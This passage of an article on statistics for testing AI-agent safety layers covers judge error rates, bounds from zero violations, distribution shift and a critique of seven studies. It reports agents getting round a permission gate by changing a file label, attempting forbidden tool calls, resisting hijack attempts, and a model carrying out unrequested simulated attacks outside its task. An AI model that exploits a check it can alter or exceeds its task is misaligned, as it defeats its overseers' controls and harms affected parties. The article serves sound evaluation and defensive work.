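
The calculations so far assume that the judge labels every command correctly and that the test cases resemble the decisions the agent will face in use. When unsafe commands are rare, a low rate of labelling errors or a small difference between the test cases and real use can matter more than the sample size.

### False alarms at low rates

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe commands that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe decisions that it labels safe. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the true unsafe-command rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 decisions, the average result is:

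| | Decisions | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 10 | 9 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109 |

The measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false. Collecting more decisions doesn't help, because the number of false alarms grows in proportion. In the running example, this judge would flag an average of 3 safe decisions in 300, so all 3 commands counted as unsafe without the layer could be false alarms.

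*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI company that runs 21 automated evaluators. Real failures become rare as a product matures, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false flags than real ones and overwhelms reviewers.

False alarms also make improvements harder to detect. If a layer halves the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.04%. Detecting that fall takes about 840,000 decisions per arm, compared with 47,000 with a perfect judge. The comparison still points in the right direction if the judge makes the same errors in both arms, but a layer can change the commands the judge evaluates, for example by rewriting them. If that lowered the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.9%, the change in false alarms alone would reduce the measured rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which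 is as large as the entire true rate.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. At a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that calls everything safe is right 99.9% of the time. The F1 score, which combines a judge's sensitivity with the share of its flags that are correct, can be high for a judge that calls everything unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models judge 571 records of agent behaviour. Always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 score of 0.690 on this test, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models. A tester therefore needs both the judge's sensitivity and its specificity.

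### Correcting for the judge's errors

If both numbers are known, the tester can work backwards from the measured rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on disease screening:

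true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.89, or 0.1%. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, the measured rate and the false-alarm rate, so a slight error in the specificity changes the answer completely:

| Specificity used in the correction | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
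| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

Even when the judge's specificity is known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags makes the corrected rate negative in about 18% of tests with 10,000 decisions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For rare events, it is unstable even with a good judge and a denominator of 0.89.

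Testers estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. These sets are often small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. That much uncertainty may be tolerable when the rate being measured is 30%, but not when it is 0.1%.

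Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test set and the calibration set. In their simulations, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did. However, they simulated no true rates between 0% and 5%, so the simulations provide little evidence about how well the interval works for rare events.

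They also asked when using a calibrated judge is better than spending the same human effort on labelling test cases directly. If sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, by their formula the judge is better only when the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points with the judge in the example, people would have to label about 190,000 decisions for calibration, even if the judge could label unlimited further decisions. Without the judge, about 15,000 human labels would be enough.

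Other methods do not change this much. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, which starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's labels on both sets. In the example, PPI++ would reduce the 15,000 human labels by only about 7%, because so few of the judge's flags are correct. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the measured rate, so 0.1% becomes 1.089%. Even a configuration that never executes an unsafe command has a measured rate of 1%, so it would need about 82,000 decisions for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 2,995 under a perfect judge.

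A simpler remedy is for people to check every flag, which in the example means about 109 checks per 10,000 decisions. Careful checking removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the unsafe commands that the judge never flagged.

### What a zero from an imperfect judge supports

If a judge has sensitivity *s*, a decision produces a correct flag with probability *s* × *p*. A test without flags therefore puts an upper bound of about 3/n on *s* × *p*, and the bound on the unsafe-command rate itself is

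p ≤ 3 ÷ (n × s)

False alarms don't weaken this bound, because they could only have added flags.

Measured sensitivities vary widely. Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, tested judges on agents that handle office workflows, and Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, on agents that operate a desktop computer. Applied to 300 decisions without a flag, some of their figures give:

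| Judge | Sensitivity | Bound for 0 flags in 300 | Decisions needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LatentRiskBench*, judge sees the workflow's history | 96% | 1.0% | 311 |
| *OSGuard*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt | 48% | 2.1% | 623 |
| *OSGuard*, the same model in a system called DeAction | 21% | 4.7% | about 1,430 |
| *LatentRiskBench*, judge sees only the final action | 9% | 11% | about 3,330 |

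The judge's sensitivity is also an estimate. Suppose a judge catches 9 of 10 known unsafe commands. If the 5% allowance for error is split equally between the estimates of sensitivity and the unsafe-command rate, the lower limit on sensitivity is about 55%. The upper bound on the rate for 300 decisions is then 2.2%, compared with 1.1% if sensitivity is treated as exactly 90%. If the judge catches 90 of 100, the bound is 1.5%.

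Since unsafe commands are too rare to collect in ordinary use, testers can plant them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserts known faults into records of clinical agents and compares each faulty record with its correct counterpart. It reports missed errors separately for the highest level of potential harm, which is sensible because a judge with good average sensitivity may still miss the worst commands. Sensitivity measured on planted faults won't apply to real use unless those faults resemble real ones.

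Human labellers also make mistakes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Two people independently labelled 80 of its conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a genuine defect. A judge's sensitivity measured against one person's labels may therefore be too high, because those labels omit some of the hardest cases.

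### Zeros by construction

In the same study, the automatic check that could fail a conversation passed all 100 in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues note that the Rogan-Gladen formula can't recover any defects from a measured rate of zero, and conclude that a zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is right when the check's sensitivity is unknown, but the 3/(ns) bound still works if the sensitivity is known and above zero.

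In this study, the check could not detect most of these defects because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A separate model judge scored the quality of the conversations, but the check did not use its scores. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model judge flagged a suspected fault in 125, and the check passed all 220. One company's developers carried out the study on their own product, but the flaw comes from how the check was set up and doesn't depend on their labels.

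The measured unsafe-command rate is also zero by construction when the same rule both blocks commands and scores them. Suppose a layer blocks every deletion outside the project folder, and the tester counts a command as unsafe if it deletes something outside it. A working layer will score zero however many decisions are tested. The 3/n bound then applies only to implementation faults, such as a path that the layer parses incorrectly. Jing's disguised commands showed that such faults are worth finding, but this kind of test can't show whether the rule covers every unsafe command.

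This design also exaggerates comparisons, including some published ones. Suppose an agent proposes 20 unsafe commands in each arm, the rule describes 12 of them, and the layer blocks those 12. Scoring by the rule shows a reduction in executed unsafe commands from 12 to 0, or 100%. The true reduction is from 20 to 8, or 60%. The layer helps, but the test misses the 8 commands that matter most for improving it.

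In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested a program that checks commands to industrial machines. It got all 50 test cases right, but it applied the same rules that had defined the right answers. The researchers therefore present the score as evidence that the inputs were sufficient under those rules, not as an independent test of safety. To test how well such rules cover unsafe commands, someone who hasn't seen the rules should decide what counts as unsafe, or the tester should check for actual damage afterwards.

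### When the judge can't see the state

The main experiment of Taukoor and colleagues shows how a judge can fail because it lacks information. An operator asks to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute. The same command text is acceptable when the light curtain, a safety sensor that uses light beams, is clear, and dangerous when something interrupts the beams.

They built 15 pairs of this kind from the rules for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. A model scored a pair only if it allowed the command in the safe state and denied it in the unsafe one. Four language models judged the pairs, first from the command alone, then with the safety rules, then with the machine's state as well:

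| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Without the state, both prompts in a pair were identical, so the few successes came from random variation between answers. With the command alone, Mistral Small denied everything and Mistral 7B allowed everything. Their accuracies were 66% and 34% because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe. Including the state in the prompt made a correct answer possible but didn't guarantee one, since Llama still denied 94% of the commands.

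The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot correct for this limit either. A judge that sees only the command gets, on average, exactly one answer right in each pair, so its sensitivity and specificity on such pairs add up to 100%. The formula divides by that sum minus 100%, which is zero here, so no number of decisions can recover the true rate.

The test was small. Taukoor and colleagues wrote most of the rules and all of the commands, and no machine executed the commands. The state information was complete and current, which it may not be in a factory. So the scores don't show how reliable these models would be in practice, though the argument about identical prompts doesn't depend on the sample.

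Office software has the same problem. In *LatentRiskBench*, sending a marketing draft can be routine or break company policy, depending on whether an earlier step put internal prices into it. On 100 such violations, the judge's sensitivity was 9% when it saw only the final action and 96% when it also had the workflow's history and records. With that context, the judge also accepted 94% of harmless cases with the same final action, so it wasn't flagging everything. A rule-based guardrail that read the earlier steps but didn't work out the resulting state still left 92% of the violations in place. A tester should therefore record the state before each command and confirm that the judge uses it.

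### Single actions and whole tasks

A judge that labels single actions well may still prevent little harm when used as a safety layer. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested this in *OSGuard*. In the first part, models classified 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the human labels on 79.9% of them.

In the second part, an agent carried out 45 complete tasks with and without that model as a guardrail. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had altered the computer so that an easy shortcut would do damage. For the task of clearing the YouTube history, for example, they added browsing history from other sites that the agent was supposed to keep. A program then checked the resulting files, permissions and settings.

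| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated refusals | – | 2 |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. It prevented 2 of 17 unsafe completions, or 12%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 36%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5 for two changes in one direction and none in the other. The result is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one. The 80% reduction that a reader might expect from the accuracy figure is far outside the interval.

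The mix of cases explains part of the gap. None of the tested models reached 60% accuracy on the 58 actions that came from the altered tasks. Most of the other actions came from a model that had invented a new task from the current screen, and these were often easy to recognise as irrelevant. Retries also matter, because the agent could make up to three proposals before the guardrail ended the run. The published scores imply that Gemini caught about 69% of unsafe actions. At that rate, at least one of three independent unsafe proposals would get through about two-thirds of the time.

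Testing single actions helps a developer find which cases the guardrail misreads, but only the complete tasks measure how much damage remains. Even two tests of complete behaviour may give different results, or may measure different things under the same name. Wang, Han and colleagues ran three agent-safety tests on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest model on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model.

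### From test cases to real use

An upper bound on the unsafe-command rate applies to the collection of cases from which the tester drew the decisions. Kaur shows that, without a further assumption, the bound does not limit the rate in real use. All the unsafe commands might occur in one kind of situation that makes up most of real use but is almost absent from the test. The test would then usually show no unsafe commands, however high the rate in real use. Kaur also found that common test prompts differ measurably from ordinary user queries.

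A developer can make the missing assumption explicit. One version states how much of real use the test leaves out. Suppose 2% of real decisions are of kinds that the test doesn't contain, and the other 98% resemble the test. With 0 unsafe commands in 300 decisions, the bound for real use is

0.98 × 1.0% + 0.02 × 100% = 3.0%

The untested 2% of decisions adds twice as much to the upper bound as everything tested, because the data don't rule out that every untested decision is unsafe. Running more of the same test can't bring the bound below 2%.

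Another version assumes a limit on how much the proportions of each kind of decision differ between the test and real use. If no kind is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the rate in use is at most five times the test rate, and the bound is 5%. Both versions assume that each kind of decision is as risky in use as in the test. Logs of real use can provide evidence for the proportions, but only for the period and users they cover.

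Randomly setting aside part of a test set doesn't check this assumption, because both parts contain the same kinds of cases. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured the difference with 44 models and 393 harmful requests. They chose the model that looked safest on one part of the data and compared it with the model that was safest on the rest. The chosen model's rate of harmful answers was 3 percentage points higher when they split the requests at random, and 11 points higher when they held out whole categories. A developer who picks the best of several safety layers should expect a similar gap on new kinds of tasks, and can estimate it by keeping some categories out of development.

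The bound also assumes that the system behaves in use as it does under test.

### Deliberate attack

Ordinary users meet hazards by accident, whereas an attacker looks for them and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
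|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

A test in which every attack fails therefore doesn't rule out success by an attacker who can try many times. In the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent failed, which gives an upper bound of 0.42% on the success rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 720 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound is defined so that this holds for a test of any size with no successful attacks, if the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester did. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 5,800 attempts, all of which fail.

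Real attempts aren't independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. A command that a fixed rule blocks always fails, so 100 copies of it are no more likely to succeed than one. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can improve, and after one success can reuse what worked, so the average over random attempts no longer describes the risk.

Ordinary and hostile decisions need separate bounds. Suppose a test contains 2,990 ordinary decisions and 10 attacks, with no unsafe commands. The pooled bound is 0.1%, but the bound for attacks alone is 26%. Kaur says that, as far as she knows, no large public collection of real attack traffic exists, so nobody can check how closely the attacks in a test resemble real ones. Anyone reporting a bound for attacks should at least state how many attempts the attackers made, what they knew about the safety layer and whether they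 could adapt after a refusal.

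## What published comparisons support

Large reductions in unsafe behaviour are clear even in small tests, but a small test can't show that the remaining rate is low. Seven studies published in 2026 illustrate both points. In each, the researchers tested safety layers they had built themselves, and in five, at least one layer let nothing unsafe through. Below, "recalculated" marks a bound, interval or p-value worked out from a study's own counts. These figures treat cases as independent unless stated otherwise.

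### A large reduction in 50 episodes

*Organizational Control Layer* tests an agent that sells goods in simulated negotiations. The researchers used a language model to write 50 hostile buyer profiles, ten for each of five types. For example, some buyers invent a personal crisis to force the price down, and others try to get the seller's bank details. The agent must not sell below $90. If it offers $85, the safety layer changes the offer to $90 and lets the negotiation continue.

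Each buyer profile ran once without the layer and once with it. The agent did something unsafe in 44 of 50 episodes without the layer (88%) and in none of the 50 with it. The layer clearly made the agent safer with these buyers. In all 44 discordant pairs, only the episode without the layer was unsafe, which gives a recalculated p-value of about 1 × 10⁻¹³. The 95% interval for the reduction is 76 to 95 percentage points.

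Zero unsafe episodes in 50 don't establish the paper's stronger claim that this kind of control "eliminates unsafe executions". The recalculated upper bound on the unsafe rate is 5.8%, or nearly 600 unsafe episodes in 10,000 negotiations with similar buyers. For any one type of buyer, the count is 0 of 10 and the bound is 26%. The same $90 floor also triggers the correction and defines the violation, so the zero for prices is partly built into the test.

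The abstract reports the fall from 88% to 0% for several language models, but the results give those two rates only for GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.5, they give the share of episodes in which the layer intercepted a threat (82% and 60%), which doesn't show how many threats got through.

A separate test ran the 50 profiles through six configurations:

| Configuration | Episodes with a violation | Valid deals |
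|---|---|---|
| No control | 47 | 3 |
| Policy reminders in the prompt | 49 | 1 |
| Check on the price only | 21 | 25 |
| Gate that only blocks | 0 | 31 |
| The layer without its corrections | 0 | 30 |
| The full layer | 0 | 47 |

The last three configurations can't be ranked on safety, because each has the same 5.8% upper bound on its unsafe-command rate. They do differ in usefulness, with 47 valid deals for the full layer against 30 for blocking. The recalculated p-value for this difference would be 0.0005 even if the failed deals overlapped in the way least favourable to the full layer. The comparison therefore still supports the claim that corrections save deals that blocking would lose.

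The same holds for a comparison with ToolGuard, another team's safety layer. Neither system let a violation through in 50 episodes, but the agent reached 50 valid deals with the new layer and 30 with ToolGuard. ToolGuard had only one retry after each refusal, and the researchers say they aren't claiming ToolGuard is intrinsically weaker.

### How many runs could have broken the rule

Mylonas and colleagues report that four rules held in all 1,416 runs of their power-grid assistant. Four language models each ran 118 tasks three times, or 354 runs per model. They give an upper bound of about 0.2% on violations, but most runs had no opportunity to break some of the rules:

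| Rule | Runs or proposals that could have broken it | Upper bound on violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| No action with side effects without approval | 180 of the 1,416 runs | 1.7% |
| No number without a source in the backend programs | 796 of the 1,416 runs | 0.4% |
| No tool outside a list of nine | 15 proposals in a separate set of 590 runs | 18% (recalculated) |
| No more than five steps per request | 8 of 354 runs exceeded this without the layer | 31% if only 8 runs tested the limit (recalculated) |

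Even these counts include repeats. The 180 approval runs come from 15 tasks, each run three times on four models. The 15 forbidden proposals arose in five repetitions of the tasks, and another test produced 9 in three repetitions. Both tests averaged three per repetition, so the layer probably faced only three different forbidden proposals, which recurred each time. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that repetitions of related tasks are not independent draws from live operation.

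The rule about permitted tools also shows why a count of zero needs a comparison. The agent executed no forbidden tool even without the layer, because the tools it named didn't exist. The 1,416 runs are therefore weaker evidence for the rule than a single test in which the researchers added a harmless tool that existed but was not on the permitted list. That tool ran when they switched the list off and didn't run when they switched it on.

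The approval rule has the strongest evidence. Without the layer, the agent executed the action in all 45 runs that required approval, and with it, in none. Counting tasks instead of runs gives 15 discordant pairs, all favoring the layer, with a recalculated p-value of 0.00006. This still supports the claim that the gate stops unapproved actions on these tasks. But a program acted as the operator, so the result doesn't show whether a person would reject a bad proposal. In the set of 590 runs, 3 of 60 ordinary proposals had the wrong arguments.

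The number of hazardous cases also matters in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents SafeGate, a layer that reads a command to a robot and authorizes it, rejects it or asks a person for more information. SafeGate authorized none of the 100 unsafe tasks in the 230-task benchmark. The recalculated upper bound on its rate of authorizing unsafe tasks is 3.0%. Using all 230 tasks would incorrectly lower it to 1.3%.

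| System | Unsafe tasks authorized (of 100) | Safe tasks authorized (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0 | 10 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

SafeGate authorized none of the 100 unsafe tasks, fewer than SELP or RoboGuard, two earlier frameworks that check commands or plans against constraints. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce differences this large (recalculated p-values below 0.0000001). Two prompted models also authorized none of the unsafe tasks, so the data don't show that SafeGate is safer than a prompted model. Its advantage over those two models is that it authorized more safe tasks.

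The benchmark also contains ambiguous tasks, for which the correct response is to ask for more information. The published percentages are consistent with 46 such tasks, which would make the total 229 rather than 230. GPT-4o, the prompted model, was more cautious on these tasks, asking in 42 of the 46 cases compared with 13 for SafeGate. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate is selective and authorizes the ambiguous tasks it can resolve. But an ambiguous command may turn out to be dangerous, and the count of unsafe tasks authorized excludes those cases.

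### Two configurations without violations

Abdullah X compares six configurations of an agent that holds a restricted file for one organisation. A specialist at a second organisation would do the job better, but the agent may not send the file there without approval. In some scenarios, the agent can also remove the sensitive content first, which makes the transfer legitimate. Four language models each worked through 96 scenarios, so each configuration has 384 episodes:

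| Configuration | Episodes with an executed violation |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 (7.0%) |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt, plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) |
| Gate that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) |
| Gate that checks the original permission and later approvals | 0 |

The detailed prompt and the second gate both had an observed rate of zero, with the same recalculated upper bound of 0.8%, or 3.1% if the four models' runs of a scenario count as one. The agent never attempted a violation with the detailed prompt, but with the gate it attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the gate stopped them all. In 44 of those episodes, the agent went on to complete the task legitimately.

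The gate had to act in 51 episodes, and none ended in a violation, which gives a recalculated upper bound of 5.7% on the share of such episodes that end in one. The agent attempted no violations under the prompt, so those results provide no evidence about what would happen if a new task or model led it to attempt one. Without a gate, the violation would take effect.

The first gate let through 22 violations and the second let through none, with a published p-value of 0.0000005. All 22 occurred in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, also changed its current label from forbidden to allowed. There are 96 episodes of this kind for each gate.

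That p-value depends on the 22 pairs being independent, but one model, DeepSeek V3.2, produced 18 of the violations. Abdullah X ran each scenario in six business settings and at four levels of pressure, with the permitted route less attractive at each higher level. DeepSeek broke the rule in all six settings at the three higher levels and in none at the lowest. The six settings may therefore amount to one test repeated six times. If each level counts once, DeepSeek's results give only three discordant pairs and a p-value of 0.25.

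The claim that the first gate has a flaw still holds, because it doesn't depend on the p-value. A gate that trusts a label the agent can change will let the agent through once the label has changed. The test also showed that some models change the label without instructions to look for a loophole. It can't show how common such models are, because two of the four never did. Abdullah X also distinguishes the flaw, which follows from the design, from its use, which varies by model.

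The first gate blocked at least one attempt in 32 episodes, but 8 of these still ended in a violation after retries. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded all 32 as safe.

In the table, the agent committed 7 violations with the original permission added to the detailed prompt and 0 without it, but this difference may be due to chance. The recalculated p-value is 0.016, which is above the Bonferroni threshold for comparing all six configurations in pairs.

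### Comparisons that found no difference

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compares three safety layers on 400 scenarios and four language models. The first judges the text of the agent's answer and stops its tools if the text fails. The second checks each proposed tool call before it runs. The third does the same and also tells the agent what was wrong so it can revise its plan.

Verma and colleagues state that each condition had 1,600 runs, but their unsafe rates can't all come from 400 runs per model. For example, 9.6% of 400 is 38.4. All the model rates fit 250 runs, and all the rates they quote for particular business areas fit 200, which is what 50 unsafe scenarios in each of five areas would give. The rates therefore probably cover only the unsafe scenarios, or 1,000 runs per condition:

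| Condition | Unsafe executions (inferred count of 1,000) | Published p-value against no layer |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 106 | – |
| Text check | 81 | 0.060 |
| Check of tool calls | 77 | 0.027 |
| Check of tool calls with revision | 71 | 0.007 |

The published p-values also fit this reading. With 1,600 runs per condition, the p-value for the check of tool calls would be about 0.004 instead of 0.027.

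The abstract reports that checking tool calls reduces unsafe executions by 33% (p = 0.007), but both figures come from the condition that also included revision. The check alone reduced unsafe executions by 27% (p = 0.027), a result that would not remain significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons. The result with revision remains significant after the correction, although the recalculated 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from 11% to 50%.

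The p-value for the difference between the text check and the tool-call check is 0.744, but the recalculated interval still runs from 2.0 points in favour of the text check to 2.8 points in favour of the tool-call check. With 1,000 runs per condition, the test had 80% power only for a large difference, such as a fall from 8.1% to 5.0%. Detecting the observed 0.4-point gap would take about 71,000 runs per condition. All conditions used the same scenarios, so a paired analysis might have more power, but it would need the result of each pair.

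Verma and colleagues also conclude that the best layer depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 2.4% unsafe executions with the text check and 6.8% with the check of tool calls, or 6 and 17 of 250 by the same inference. The recalculated p-value is about 0.03, which isn't significant after correction for four models. The comparison therefore doesn't establish their conclusion, which deserves a larger test.

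*Mind the GAP* tests whether enforcement deters agents from attempting forbidden tool calls. Six models handled requests for protected data in three modes: no monitoring, silent recording of violations, and enforcement, which blocked violations and removed personal data from tool outputs. With about 252 runs per model and mode, the largest difference in attempt rates between no monitoring and enforcement was 4.5 percentage points, and no difference was significant.

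According to the paper, the test could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points. For the model with the largest difference, the recalculated interval extends about 8 points on either side of the estimate, so a difference of 12 points remains possible. The 252 runs are three repetitions of 84 cases, and if the repetitions were identical, the smallest reliably detectable difference would rise to about 20 points. Pooling the six models would lower it to between 4 and 5 points if the repetitions were independent and enforcement affected all the models alike.

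A larger sample wouldn't settle the question, however, because the design could hardly have detected a deterrent effect. The agent learned about the enforcement only when the program refused a call, and attempting that one forbidden call was enough to make the run count as unsafe. A better test would announce the gate in the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did, or count attempts after the first refusal.

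The abstract's statement that enforcement had no detectable deterrent effect is accurate, but the introduction's claim that models attempt forbidden calls at the same rate with and without enforcement is too strong. The paper's finding that enforcement reduced leaks of personal data is better supported. With the neutral prompt, the reductions ranged from 6 to 31 points. Some reduction was to be expected, since the enforcement layer blocked the forbidden calls and removed the data.

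### Sixty thousand synthetic cases

The largest of the seven tests is in *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026). The paper's layer uses fixed rules to allow an agent's proposed action, deny it or send it to a person. A prohibition always overrides a permission. An action goes to a person if it matches no rule or lacks required evidence, such as an approved change request.

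A program generated 60,000 cases, 2,000 from each of 30 random seeds. The layer's decisions matched the benchmark's labels in 98.9% of cases, and it never allowed an action that it should have stopped. Dividing 3 by 60,000 gives an upper bound of 0.005% on the rate of such errors, but only cases that call for a denial or a review belong in the denominator. If these were half the total, the bound would be 0.01%.

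Either figure describes only what the generator produces. New seeds draw new cases from the same generator, so they can't reveal a kind of request its designers didn't think of. The layer is also deterministic, so a thousand cases with the same relevant features test it only once. If the 60,000 cases amounted to 100 distinct situations, the bound for new situations of the same kind would be 3%. For a layer like this, the number of distinct combinations of rules and evidence is more informative than the number of cases.

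A smaller test in the same study is closer to real decisions. Two people independently labelled 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, without seeing the systems' answers, and agreed on all of them. On these cases, the rule-based systems were more cautious than the people, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human decisions more closely than the rule-based systems did. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The synthetic results still support the claim that the layer follows its rules on those cases, but they don't establish a rate of 0.005% in a real company.

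### The seven studies side by side

| Study | Cases per arm | Main result | Bound or interval | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Organizational Control Layer* | 50 episodes | 44 unsafe without the layer, 0 with it | Below 5.8% with the layer (recalculated) | Large reduction with these hostile buyers |
| Mylonas and colleagues | 45 runs that required approval | 45 unapproved actions without the layer, 0 with it | Below 1.7% over 180 runs on four models | The approval gate works on 15 tasks |
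| Obi and colleagues | 100 unsafe tasks | 0 authorized, against 26 and 39 for earlier frameworks | Below 3.0% (recalculated) | Safer than those frameworks, not shown to be safer than a prompted model |
| Abdullah X | 96 episodes with a misleading label | 22 violations with one gate, 0 with the other | Below 3.1% for the second gate (recalculated) | A gate shouldn't trust a label the agent can change |
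| Verma and colleagues | About 1,000 runs (inferred) | 8.1% unsafe with a text check, 7.7% with a tool-call check | Difference of −2.0 to 2.8 points (recalculated) | Tool-call checks with revision help, but the two checks can't be ranked |
| *Mind the GAP* | About 252 runs per model | Largest difference in attempts 4.5 points | About 8 points either way (recalculated) | Fewer leaks, with deterrence untested |
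| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues | 60,000 synthetic cases | No action wrongly allowed | Below 0.005% at best (recalculated) | The layer follows its rules on generated cases |

None of these results is an unsafe-command rate for ordinary use, because all seven studies used cases written or generated for the test, and most of the cases in the table were chosen because they were hazardous. Most of the studies also count runs or episodes rather than decisions. Readers therefore can't rank the seven layers by their percentages. For example, a 0% rate against hostile buyers and a 7.1% rate on unsafe office tasks come from tests of different layers on different hazards.

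The reports differ most in how easily an outsider can check them. Mylonas and colleagues give the number of applicable runs for almost every rate, a bound for every rate of zero, and the number of distinct prompts (87 of 118). *Mind the GAP* states its minimum detectable effect and repeats its main tests with one run per case. Verma and colleagues give percentages and p-values, so readers have to infer the counts from the rounded percentages.

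### Percentages without counts

A result from the UK's AISI shows how much can depend on the missing counts. In September 2026, AISI reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the developer's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

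Several sets of counts round to these percentages, and they differ greatly as evidence:

| Possible counts, Astra and Sol | 95% interval for the difference | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 24 and 1 of 16 | −3 to 44 points | 0.11 |
| 14 of 48 and 3 of 48 | 8 to 38 points | 0.006 |
| 28 of 96 and 6 of 96 | 12 to 33 points | below 0.0001 |

Judging from the rounded percentages, each model had at least 48 runs, assuming that both had the same number and that the percentages are not averages over several tasks. Publishing the two counts and the number of distinct scenarios would resolve the uncertainty.

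### A short reporting template

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for measures of uncertainty and formal documentation of results. It doesn't prescribe a type of interval or a sample size, so developers have to choose both.

Kaur's conditions for a clean test supply most of a short template. The developer should publish the upper bound, state the claim it is meant to support, explain why the trials are approximately independent, and say what connects the test to real use. For an agent, the report also needs the raw counts and evidence that the labels are correct. Here is the template filled in for the approval rule in the power-grid study:

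| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The layer prevents actions with side effects from running without approval |
| Configuration | Mistral-Nemo 12B at temperature zero, with nine permitted tools and all safety checks on |
| Counts | 0 unapproved actions in 45 runs that required approval, against 45 of 45 without the layer |
| Bound | 6.4%, one-sided 95%, Clopper-Pearson (recalculated) |
| Independence | 15 tasks with three runs each, or a bound of 18% if each task counts once (recalculated) |
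| Labels | A program compared the log of executed actions with the approvals, and a manual check of 50 runs in a related test found no errors |
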